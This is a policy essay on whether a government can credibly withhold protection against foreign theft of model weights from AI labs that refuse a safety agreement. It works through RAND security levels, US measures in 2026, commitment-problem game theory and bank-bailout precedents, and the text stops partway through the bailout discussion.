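# Can governments credibly refuse security help to uncooperative AI labs?

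## What could be stolen, and what help a government can give

Frontier labs are the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want those models, and a private company would struggle to keep a determined state out by itself. Its own government can help. That government may also want the labs to sign a safety agreement, a set of safety commitments that every frontier lab accepts. It could try to get them to sign by telling them that only those that do will receive its help against foreign spies.

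The threat to refuse security help is hard to carry out. If a rival state steals from a holdout (a lab that refused to sign), the country is hurt about as much as if the lab had signed, so a government that foresees this may protect the holdout anyway. How hard the threat is to carry out depends on what there is to steal, how well the labs guard it, and what a state can do for them that they can't do for themselves.

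### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights contain the model's capabilities.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those models are old now and the sums have grown, but this gap is what makes theft attractive. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the data, the research or the months of computing that went into them. He still needs hardware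 to run the model on, and he needs the architecture, which is the layout of calculations that use the weights. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a much smaller piece of information, more employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers use a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts, but these controls are not part of the weights. Training also gives the model some tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it with further training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American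 models to its own ends.

No one can recover stolen weights. The thief takes a copy, so the lab still has its model and may not notice the theft, and the thief can make any number of further copies. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Help is therefore worth very little unless it comes before the theft.

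The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the notable developments in AI since January 2025, and a theft of frontier weights is not among them. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the list is short and dates from February 2026, and a theft could well have stayed secret. According to RAND, most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

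There are confirmed thefts of related assets. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced models. It also describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American firms. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

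### How well the labs guard them

RAND's study is the usual reference for what good protection would mean. Based on interviews with about thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, it lists 38 ways to gain access to a lab's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in. It also sorts attackers into five grades by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each.

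| Level | Attacker that the system should probably stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through interfaces that resist copying, a programme against insider threats |
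| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority an attacking state gives the target. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL5 is meant for the handful of targets that such a state prioritizes most, and a leading AI model could plausibly be one of them.

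In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. More recently, Gekker and colleagues, who come from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, estimated that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from the national security community. They don't grade individual labs, but their estimate implies that labs in general had not yet reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and a lab's own unhappy staff. CSET, writing before the American measures of 2026, described the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by China.

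Irregular sells security testing to frontier labs and governments, and the paper discloses that the company may profit if the paper's recommendations are adopted. RAND had independent reviewers read the paper along with that disclosure. The conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, and perhaps with the more pessimistic timelines.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, a lab can buy all the protection it needs and has little to fear from losing the state's help. If the second group is right, the state's help adds little protection. A government can bargain with security help only if the truth lies between these views and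 the help gives a lab substantial protection that it can't buy.

### What a state can add

The case for that middle position rests on a few things that governments have and companies lack.

Intelligence agencies sometimes know which foreign service is targeting which company, and how. Labs have limited access to this information because most of it is classified. CSET concedes that some of it will always be too sensitive to share, since a warning can reveal its source, but notes that agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. Companies are even less able to do counter-intelligence themselves. A lab can dismiss an employee it suspects of working for a foreign state, but it has no authority to investigate the people who recruited him.

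An ordinary commercial background check of staff covers criminal records and past employment. A government security clearance also examines debts, foreign contacts and travel, and drug use, and sometimes includes a polygraph test. Applicants who lie may face legal penalties as well as losing the job. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or running selected parts of the process, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance.

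A government can also test a lab's defenses. Labs already hire red teams, people who attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A government's own hackers have tools and knowledge of real attacks that no private red team can match, and they can attack a lab as a hostile agency would. Governments can also have secure sites of their own. The US Department of Energy's laboratories guard nuclear secrets and already have the physical security, and some of the expertise, that SL5 would require.

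These kinds of help differ in how badly a lab would miss them. Only the state can provide classified warnings, counter-intelligence and the legal force behind a clearance, but a lab can buy testing and secure buildings, up to a point. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab refused government help could still reach SL4 with its own money, and would mainly lose the last step, which protects against the attackers that matter most to the country. Gekker and colleagues doubt that a lab would pay for that step even if it could, because each further layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while most of the benefit goes to the public and not to the company.

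### What the US government offers, and on what terms

By the end of 2026 the American government worked extensively with the frontier labs, but its arrangements for testing models were more developed than those for guarding them.

A small office in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By that month it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, bringing the number of participating labs to five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Government evaluators examine a model before its release, often in a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and can do so in classified settings.

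Participation is voluntary, and the agreements also provide for sharing information with the labs. An evaluation of this kind shows what a thief could do with a model but doesn't make the model harder to steal. It may even create another target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

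The office is also weak. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had the centre's staff reporting informally to one of its own offices. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Any heavy protection for the labs will have to come from elsewhere, most likely the intelligence agencies.

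Those agencies are central to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The access comes with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Early access is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that labs cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

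It is harder to establish what a lab gets for taking part. The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Mingyan Liu complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The public record offers little firmer evidence of a reward for cooperating than the Congressional Research Service's view that participants may get closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies, in exchange for more probing questions about their models.

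Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which covers protective help in the strict sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, he directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The summary mentions no requirement that a lab first accept any safety commitment. The June order also provides for a voluntary clearinghouse in which government and industry find and fix software vulnerabilities together, though the Treasury, which leads it, had made no specific request for money to run it.

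There is also something like a safety agreement, a one-page White House accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, signed in late September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists their promises, which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of the terms CBS News reports makes security help depend on signing it or keeping the promises.

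The proposal would combine these two strands. The government would give threat warnings, vetting, testing and secure sites only to labs that joined a safety agreement and kept to it. Other labs would have to protect themselves. Gekker and colleagues come close to a modest version of this when they discuss a body through which labs would share news of attacks. To stop free-riding, they suggest, members might have to report their own incidents to keep their access to everyone else's. Those reports are part of what makes the body useful, so the requirement serves the body's own purpose. The larger proposal would use protection against foreign spies to enforce separate commitments about how labs build and release their models. A government that withheld that protection would be accepting a greater chance that a rival state obtains the weights.

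## Why the threat to withhold help may be empty

No one seems to have published this argument in full for AI labs, but economists and strategists worked out its parts decades ago. A simple game between one government and one lab combines those parts.

### A game in three moves

The government first announces that only labs that join the safety agreement will get protective help, which here means any state assistance that makes theft less likely. The lab then joins or refuses. If it refuses, the government decides whether to help it anyway. The announcement doesn't bind the government, so it does whatever looks best at the time.

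Six quantities decide the outcome:

- p₀ is the chance that a rival state steals the lab's weights within a year if the lab has no help.
- p₁ is the chance of theft if the lab has help.
- H is the harm that a theft does to the whole country, including the lab.
- k is what the help costs the government.
- L is the part of the harm that falls on the lab itself.
- c is what joining costs the lab, for example through slower releases.

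The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. Suppose the lab has refused to join. If the government leaves it alone, the expected harm is p₀H. If the government helps, the expected harm falls to p₁H, but the government pays k. It therefore prefers to withhold help only if

(p₀ − p₁)H < k.

The left side is the harm that help would prevent. The value of the lab's signature appears on neither side, because the lab has already refused and the government can no longer change that.

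The lab can work all this out before it chooses. If it believes the threat, it expects to lose p₀L by holding out and p₁L + c by joining, so it joins only if

(p₀ − p₁)L > c.

If it expects to get help either way, joining costs it c and brings it nothing, so it holds out.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Suppose help cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. A theft would cost the country $100 billion, including $20 billion to the lab. Help costs $1 billion, and joining costs the lab $2 billion.

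| What happens | Expected cost to the government | Expected cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab joins, government helps | $11bn | $4bn |
| Lab holds out, government helps anyway | $11bn | $2bn |
| Lab holds out, government withholds help | $30bn | $6bn |

If a lab refuses to join the safety agreement, the government can prevent $20 billion of expected harm by spending $1 billion on security help, so it helps. (These figures exclude the value to the government of the agreement itself.) The lab foresees this and holds out, which costs it $2 billion instead of the $4 billion it would cost to join. If it had believed the threat, it would have expected holding out to cost $6 billion and would have joined. A threat is credible only if the government would still want to carry it out after it had failed to deter the lab, and here the government would rather help.

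The result holds even if the numbers change a lot. With everything else unchanged, H would have to fall below $5 billion before refusal made sense. Refusal would also make sense if the help cut the chance of theft by less than one percentage point, because it would then prevent less than $1 billion of harm. But help that weak would be worth less than $0.2 billion to the lab, which would have to pay $2 billion to join, so the lab would not join to get it.

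In general, the threat works only if p₀ − p₁ is greater than c/L and smaller than k/H. More effective help makes a refusal worse for both the lab and the country. In the example, c/L is 0.1 and k/H is 0.01, so the threat fails however effective the help is. Because H includes L, it is at least as large as L, so the threat can work only if k is larger than c, meaning that helping costs the government more than joining costs the lab.

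The promise to help labs that join has a similar weakness. Once a lab has signed, the government gains by helping it only if (p₀ − p₁)H is greater than k, and in that case it would also help a holdout. A government that decides each case on its merits can't make both the promise and the threat credible. It needs another reason to treat signatories and holdouts differently.

The three moves leave out the possibility that the lab changes its mind. A government might withhold help for a few months to see whether the lab gives in. In the example, a year without help costs the lab $4 billion in expected losses, so it would give in only if it expected the refusal to last more than six months. Six months of refusal would cost the country about $9.5 billion, after subtracting the money saved on help. A government that valued the lab's signature at more than that might accept the loss. However, the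 lab would first have to believe that the government could hold out for six months, and a theft even in the first week would be permanent.

### Older versions of the problem

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) gives the classic account of such threats. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does so is only reporting what it would do anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would not want to do it, even after another driver refused. His threat fails unless the other driver can see that he has changed his own incentives so that he would want to carry it out.

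The threat to withhold help from a lab is empty if the government, when it makes the last move, would do better by helping. The fact that a theft hurts the country more than the lab does not by itself make the threat empty. *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out.

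Schelling also noticed that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. When one party has lost the power to help itself, the other has to take on the burden. He borrowed Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of spending an annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistible. A lab could do something similar by neglecting its own security. If the lab would be easy to rob without help but fairly safe with it, p₀ − p₁ is large, and the government has the most to lose by withholding help. This is a form of moral hazard, which means taking less care because you expect someone else to bear the loss.

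The economist James Buchanan described the helper's side of the problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* presents Buchanan's main version as a game in which each side ranks four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The helper scores 4 if she helps and the recipient works hard, and 3 if she helps and he slacks. She scores 2 or 1 if she refuses, so she is better off helping whatever he does. If he gets help, the recipient scores 4 by slacking and 3 by working, so he slacks. A lab deciding whether to join the agreement is in much the same position as a recipient deciding whether to work. The government would like the lab to join, but prefers helping a holdout to leaving it exposed.

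*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002) reports the usual lesson of the dilemma, that the helper can get her best result only by moving before the recipient. The government does announce its threat first, but that doesn't count as moving first if it can decide again later. In Buchanan's game, where each choice is yes or no, moving first isn't enough anyway, and Sescon shows that the outcome is the same whoever does it. A helper who starts by refusing outright can make the recipient work, but she then scores 2, and she would rather help a recipient who doesn't work and score 3. She needs a rule that commits her to help him later if he works and to refuse if he doesn't.

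Buchanan thought that people could escape the dilemma if they were tough enough. As Alain Marciano explains in ProMarket, the Samaritan would have to endure the short-term pain of refusing so that the recipient eventually made an effort, and Buchanan believed that modern people had become too "soft" to do this. Toughness would be less use to a government facing a holdout. Buchanan's Samaritan has to watch somebody else suffer, whereas a government that refuses a lab exposes its own country, so even a completely unsentimental government would help. Miquel-Florensa (2013), in *Dynamic contractual incentives in the face of a Samaritans’s dilemma*, studies a closer case, in which a funder shares the benefits of a project with the agent he pays to carry it out and can't commit himself to end the contract before the project is complete. The pain of refusing a lab may also last, since no one can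 get stolen weights back.

The example that fits best comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), in which a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. If people knew that it would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

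Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available at the time, taking what has already happened as given. They show that a consistent policy can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even if policymakers understand the economy and want exactly what society wants. People act on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government responds, people have already made those choices, so it has no reason to consider how expectations of its response shaped them. Economists call the difficulty of binding oneself now to an act one will not want to perform later a commitment problem. Governments have rescued banks many times, and the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that the public learns from earlier rescues and may not believe an announcement that there will be no more.

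### When refusing costs little

The threat can be credible against a lab far behind the frontier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft from such a lab would cost the country $3 billion and the lab $0.5 billion. Help would cost the government $1 billion and prevent only $0.6 billion of expected harm, so the government would rather not give it. But the help would be worth only $0.1 billion to the lab, which would sign only if joining cost less than that. Joining may well cost little for a small company with few products to delay. The government could then recruit it with the threat, though the agreement would gain little from a lab whose models are years behind the leaders'. If the lab caught up, H would rise and the threat would stop being credible just as the lab became important.

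The threat is more likely to be credible if help is scarce. The government has a limited number of skilled hackers and counter-intelligence officers, and training more takes years, so it can't always buy more protection for $1 billion, as the calculation so far assumes. If guarding the holdout meant taking people away from an equally important lab that had joined, the cost of helping would include the $20 billion of extra risk to that lab. The government would then lose nothing by putting the member first. It could keep both its promise to members and its threat to holdouts, because it would have to leave one of the labs unprotected anyway.

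The threat to withhold help works best when the labs are close to equal. If a lab that refused to sign had a clearly better model than the members, it would still have the stronger claim on scarce security staff. The government would also find it hard to maintain a shortage on purpose. If an extra team could prevent $20 billion of harm, the government would have a strong reason to find one, and the lab may expect it to.

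### Teaching the other labs a lesson

A government may refuse one lab in order to influence the rest. If R is the value of that lesson, withholding help makes sense when

(p₀ − p₁)H < k + R.

In the main example, R would have to be more than $19 billion. With four other labs watching, each lab's signature would have to be worth about $4.75 billion, and all four would have to sign because of the refusal.

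Schelling's example of a useful reputation is an insurance company. It can threaten to take a dispute to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to consider all its future claims. But an insurer spreads its losses from fighting claims over many small cases. A government dealing with a handful of frontier labs would have to risk a very large loss in one case to gain an advantage in a few others. That risk would be more worthwhile if defence contractors or other companies also saw that the government carries out its threats.

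Even with many cases, reputation can fail to make a threat credible. Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain could respond with a ruinous price war, but its only reason to do so would be to frighten off later competitors. In the last town there are none left, so the chain won't fight there. Everyone knows this in advance, so a fight in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last competitor, and the chain won't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called the result a paradox because he accepted the logic but didn't expect sensible people to behave that way.

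In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the chain's threat can still work. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain gains by fighting early on, because this keeps them unsure whether it does. The effect fades as the last towns approach. This suggests that a government should be toughest with the first lab to hold out, and that its toughness will be less believable when only one or two labs remain outside. But the labs and the government don't face a known last round, because the same companies release new models every year. This weakens Selten's argument and makes a reputation for toughness more valuable.

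The bigger obstacle is secrecy. Schelling pointed out that someone who stakes his reputation on a position needs both the position and the outcome to be public. Most of the help that matters here is classified, so other labs might never find out whether the government had abandoned a holdout. The government could refuse help in public and still hunt the foreign agents targeting the lab, since much counter-intelligence work doesn't need the lab's consent. A lab that expected this quiet protection would be less afraid of a public refusal, and so would the labs watching it.

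### Binding the decision in advance

A legislature could take the choice away from the officials who would otherwise give in. Schelling describes American negotiators who can hold firmer because Congress has fixed their limits by law and won't meet again in time to change them. Congress could forbid agencies from spending money to protect any lab outside the agreement. If breaking the law carried a penalty V for the officials concerned, they would withhold help when (p₀ − p₁)H was less than k + V.

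Kydland and Prescott give patents as an example of a similar commitment that works well. Once a product has been invented, the efficient choice is to let everyone copy it. Governments still grant patents because people would invent less if they expected to lose them, and hardly anyone proposes reconsidering patent protection after each invention. But patent owners will go to court to defend their patents, while a law that left a lab unprotected would have few such defenders. Labs that had paid to join might object to a holdout getting the same help for free, but they would also suffer if a rival state got hold of a frontier model.

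Schelling saw this difficulty in threats generally. Once a threat has failed, it has no further use as a deterrent, and both sides want to undo the commitment. The lab that held out would ask for an exemption, and the security agencies would support it. Congress could repeal the law, or officials could reinterpret it or use any emergency clause it contained. Schelling notes that a vague commitment is easier to escape, and people could argue at length about whether a lab that had accepted half of an agreement's terms had "joined". He also warns that such a commitment often just moves the bargaining to someone else, and that it holds only if that person is hard to reach or has less reason to concede.

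If the law did bind, the government would have to withhold help from a lab that refused anyway, perhaps because the lab found the agreement more burdensome than officials had guessed. Let B be the value of the lab's signature and r the chance that it refuses despite a believable threat. Without the law, the government helps the lab and gets no signature. With the law, it gains B with probability 1 − r and suffers the extra $19 billion loss from the example with probability r. The law is therefore worth having only if (1 − r)B is greater than $19 billion times r. B must exceed about $2.1 billion if the risk of refusal is 10%, and $19 billion if it is 50%. A government that is confident it understands the lab therefore has a good case for binding itself, provided it can find a law that will hold, but doing so would be a large gamble for a government that doesn't understand the lab.

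Delegating the decision to withhold help avoids the need for a law that no one can change. Schelling suggests giving the decision to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who doesn't suffer the further consequences. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) recounts that Buchanan also wanted institutions that would keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. For AI labs, this would mean an office that is judged by how many labs keep to the agreement and is not blamed for a theft. In the United States, however, the intelligence agencies would provide most of the serious help. Their job is to stop foreign spies, so they would probably be the least willing to leave a lab exposed. An independent office could control them only if the president let it, and he could overrule it on the day a warning came in.

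### Anger, division and doubt

The argument so far assumes that the government weighs harms against benefits. Schelling allows that a threat may also be believable because the person making it is vengeful enough to accept harm to himself. In one of his examples, a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Officials who feel a company has defied them may refuse to help it even if refusing does great harm to the country.

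Suppose the lab thinks the government will carry out the threat with probability q, and expects to get help if it joins. It will join if q(p₀ − p₁)L is greater than c. In the main example, q must be above one half. If joining cost only $0.2 billion, q would only have to be above one in twenty. A threat that a calculating government would never carry out can therefore still persuade a lab to join, if the lab is unsure what sort of government it faces and joining costs little.

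Work on Buchanan's dilemma gives some support for this. In one standard form of the dilemma, people save too little because they expect somebody to rescue them. Lagerlöf (1999) showed that this result depends on everyone having complete information, and that slight uncertainty makes an almost efficient outcome possible. His subject was saving, so the result doesn't carry over directly to security help for AI labs, but it is a reason not to treat the three-move game as a firm prediction.

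Deliberately creating this kind of doubt can do a government serious harm. In the example, a government that is angry enough to carry out its threat accepts an extra $19 billion in expected costs. One that only pretends to be angry will have to back down when a lab tests it. Schelling observes that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make people sceptical of the next one.

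When government is divided, withholding help requires no decision, while giving it may require several agencies to agree on money, clearances and legal authority. A holdout might go unprotected simply because officials couldn't settle who should help it, but the same confusion could leave a member unprotected after it had signed. The lab's decision therefore depends on how much joining improves its chance of getting help. If joining raises that chance by d, the lab joins only when d(p₀ − p₁)L is greater than c. In the example, d has to be more than 50 percentage points, which it wouldn't be if the government were unreliable towards members and holdouts alike.

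### The holdout as the easiest target

In the game so far, the holdout is the only lab a thief could rob. Real labs have enemies in common, and protecting one affects the danger to the others. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, developed a framework for such problems, using airline security as their example. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* explains that an airline can screen its own passengers' bags perfectly and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline, because nobody inspects transferred bags again. Each airline's spending on screening is therefore worth less if the others don't screen.

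How much one careless member matters depends on how the members' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished the weakest-link rule, where everyone gets only the smallest amount of protection that anyone provides, from the best-shot rule, where the largest single effort counts for all. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied both rules, and a third in which only total effort matters, to the reliability of systems that depend on many people. If several labs have models of similar quality, keeping a frontier capability from a rival state looks most like the weakest-link case, because the rival needs only one of the models and will go to the lab that is easiest to steal from.

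In an example with five equally advanced labs and the same invented numbers, a thief picks one target and has a 30% chance of success against an unprotected lab or 10% against a protected one. If the government protects four or fewer labs, the thief targets an unprotected one, and the chance of a theft stays at 30%. The chance falls to 10% only when the government protects all five. Helping the first four labs therefore brings the country no benefit until it also helps the fifth, which brings the whole $20 billion. A government that left a single holdout exposed would waste the $4 billion it had spent on the members.

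The threat to withhold security help gets weaker as more labs join the agreement. When there are few members, thieves have other easy targets, and protecting one more lab makes little difference. Once every lab but one has joined, the holdout is the only easy target left, and it knows this. The members also want it protected, because a theft from the holdout could give their foreign competitors a model as good as theirs.

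In a less extreme case, a thief who finds the members harder to rob would shift some of his effort to the holdout without giving up on the others. This might raise the holdout's chance of being robbed without help from 30% to 45%. If help would still lower that chance to 10%, refusing it would add $35 billion to the country's expected harm, up from $20 billion before. The holdout's gain from help would also rise from $4 billion to $7 billion, so it would be keener to join if it believed the threat. But the government would now need a reputation gain, or a legal penalty on its officials, of more than $34 billion to carry out the threat.

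Extra protection for the members diverts fewer attacks to the holdout if the attacker doesn't have to choose between labs. A leading state can run its standard operations against every frontier lab at once, but even it has to ration its top-priority operations, so the diversion matters more for those. The diversion also depends on the labs being close substitutes. If the holdout's model were well behind the best, an attacker might prefer a harder attempt on a leading lab, and the country would lose less by leaving the holdout without help.

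## Bank rescues: the original too-big-to-fail problem

Governments have faced this problem with banks for much longer than with AI labs. A government wants banks and their lenders to believe it will let a careless bank fail. But when a large bank is about to fail, a rescue often looks better than letting the failure harm everyone else. A bank is "too big to fail" when people expect the government to rescue it for this reason.

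The damage from a bank failure spreads because of how banks get their money. They borrow from depositors and others who can take it back at once or within days, and they lend much of it out for years. If too many of them withdraw on the same day, even a bank with sound loans can run out of cash. Customers of similar banks then have a reason to withdraw their money quickly too. Banks also lend to each other, so a failure at one causes losses at others.

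### Three rescues and a bankruptcy

In 1984 Continental Illinois of Chicago was one of the ten largest banks in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. Many of its loans to oil and gas companies had gone bad, and it relied on deposits from abroad that were far above the $100,000 limit of federal deposit insurance. Rumours in May set off a run. On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) joined a group of banks in providing $2 billion of capital, and promised that no depositor or other general creditor would lose anything. Officials worried about the nearly 2,300 other banks that had money at Continental, 66 of which had more there than their entire capital. In July the FDIC took about 80% of the parent company, and the top managers had to leave.

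That September, Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, told a congressional committee that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. An Australian National University article credits Congressman Stewart McKinney with popularising the phrase "too big to fail" that year to describe the Continental rescue. Conover had made things worse by giving a number, because lenders now knew which banks were safe to lend to however their managers behaved, and the twelfth-largest bank had a reason to grow so that it would be protected too.

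Congress tried to limit such rescues in 1991 by ordering the FDIC to handle each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least. This often meant losses on deposits above the insurance limit. But Congress also let officials set the rule aside if following it would endanger the financial system. Doing so requires approval from the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president, and from two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

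The investment bank Lehman Brothers wasn't covered by that law. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is Too Big to Fail Over?* (2023) puts its liabilities at around $650 billion when it filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. Six months earlier the Federal Reserve had lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy a smaller investment bank, Bear Stearns, so Lehman's creditors had some reason to expect help, but they got none. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt for other financial firms. In exchange the government took a stake of almost 80%, and AIG's chief executive lost his job. By early October Congress had approved $700 billion for further rescues.

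Officials later said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked the collateral for a loan, though critics dispute this. Either way, any lesson other firms drew from the bankruptcy about relying on the government lasted only until the next day, when the government rescued AIG. Officials had also seen how much damage a refusal could do, which made any later threat to refuse help harder to believe. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015) lists Citigroup, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the other large firms that failed or needed extraordinary help in that crisis.

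Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, was much smaller, with about $209 billion in assets. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most banks can survive such losses for a while because their depositors are insured and leave their money in the bank, but uninsured deposits financed 80% of SVB's assets, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2024). On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, the largest single-day bank run in American history according to Scott and Kortje's *Lender of Last Resort* (2025). Regulators closed the bank the next day.

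SVB was not on the international list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and a 2018 law had exempted American banks of its size from some of the stricter rules. Yet on Sunday 12 March officials used the 1991 exception to protect all of SVB's deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. They did the same for Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. Covering the uninsured deposits at the two banks cost the FDIC about $16 billion, which it recovered through a levy on other banks. Even so, the panic brought down a third large bank, First Republic, in May.

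A few days before the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the government could have sincerely said that it would never rescue the bank's uninsured depositors. It then rescued them, less because of the bank's size than because customers of many similar banks might have run next. An official list of important firms is therefore a poor guide to which ones a government will save. An AI lab could likewise fall outside every official category and still expect help if a foreign intelligence service targeted it.

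### How an expected rescue changes behaviour

In all three rescues the shareholders lost most or all of their money, and senior managers lost their jobs. The prospect of such a rescue still creates moral hazard, mainly through the creditors. Lenders normally charge a bank more interest when it takes more risks, because they could lose money. Lenders who expect a rescue don't ask for the extra interest, so the bank can borrow cheaply, take bigger risks and earn more for its owners in good years.

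The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* attributes the problem to creditors' beliefs rather than to poor management or unethical conduct. The finance scholar Darrell Duffie gives a similar account of the years before 2008, when creditors competed to lend to the largest firms at very low rates because they seemed to believe that the government would not let those firms fail. He adds that the creditors were right about the reason. Nobody had developed a safe way to wind up a large bank, so enormous costs and contagion were unavoidable when Lehman did fail.

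The moral hazard would be more direct at an AI lab than at a bank, because the managers who decide how much to spend on security would themselves be counting on the state for help. It would not depend on creditors' misjudgment.

Expected rescues can also lead banks to take the same risks at the same time. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, trace this to the tools governments use. When banks can't renew their short-term loans, a central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them for troubled banks alone. Low rates take money from savers, finance poor projects throughout the economy and encourage the next round of risky borrowing. Much of this cost is the same however many banks need saving, so the central bank will cut rates only if enough of them are in trouble.

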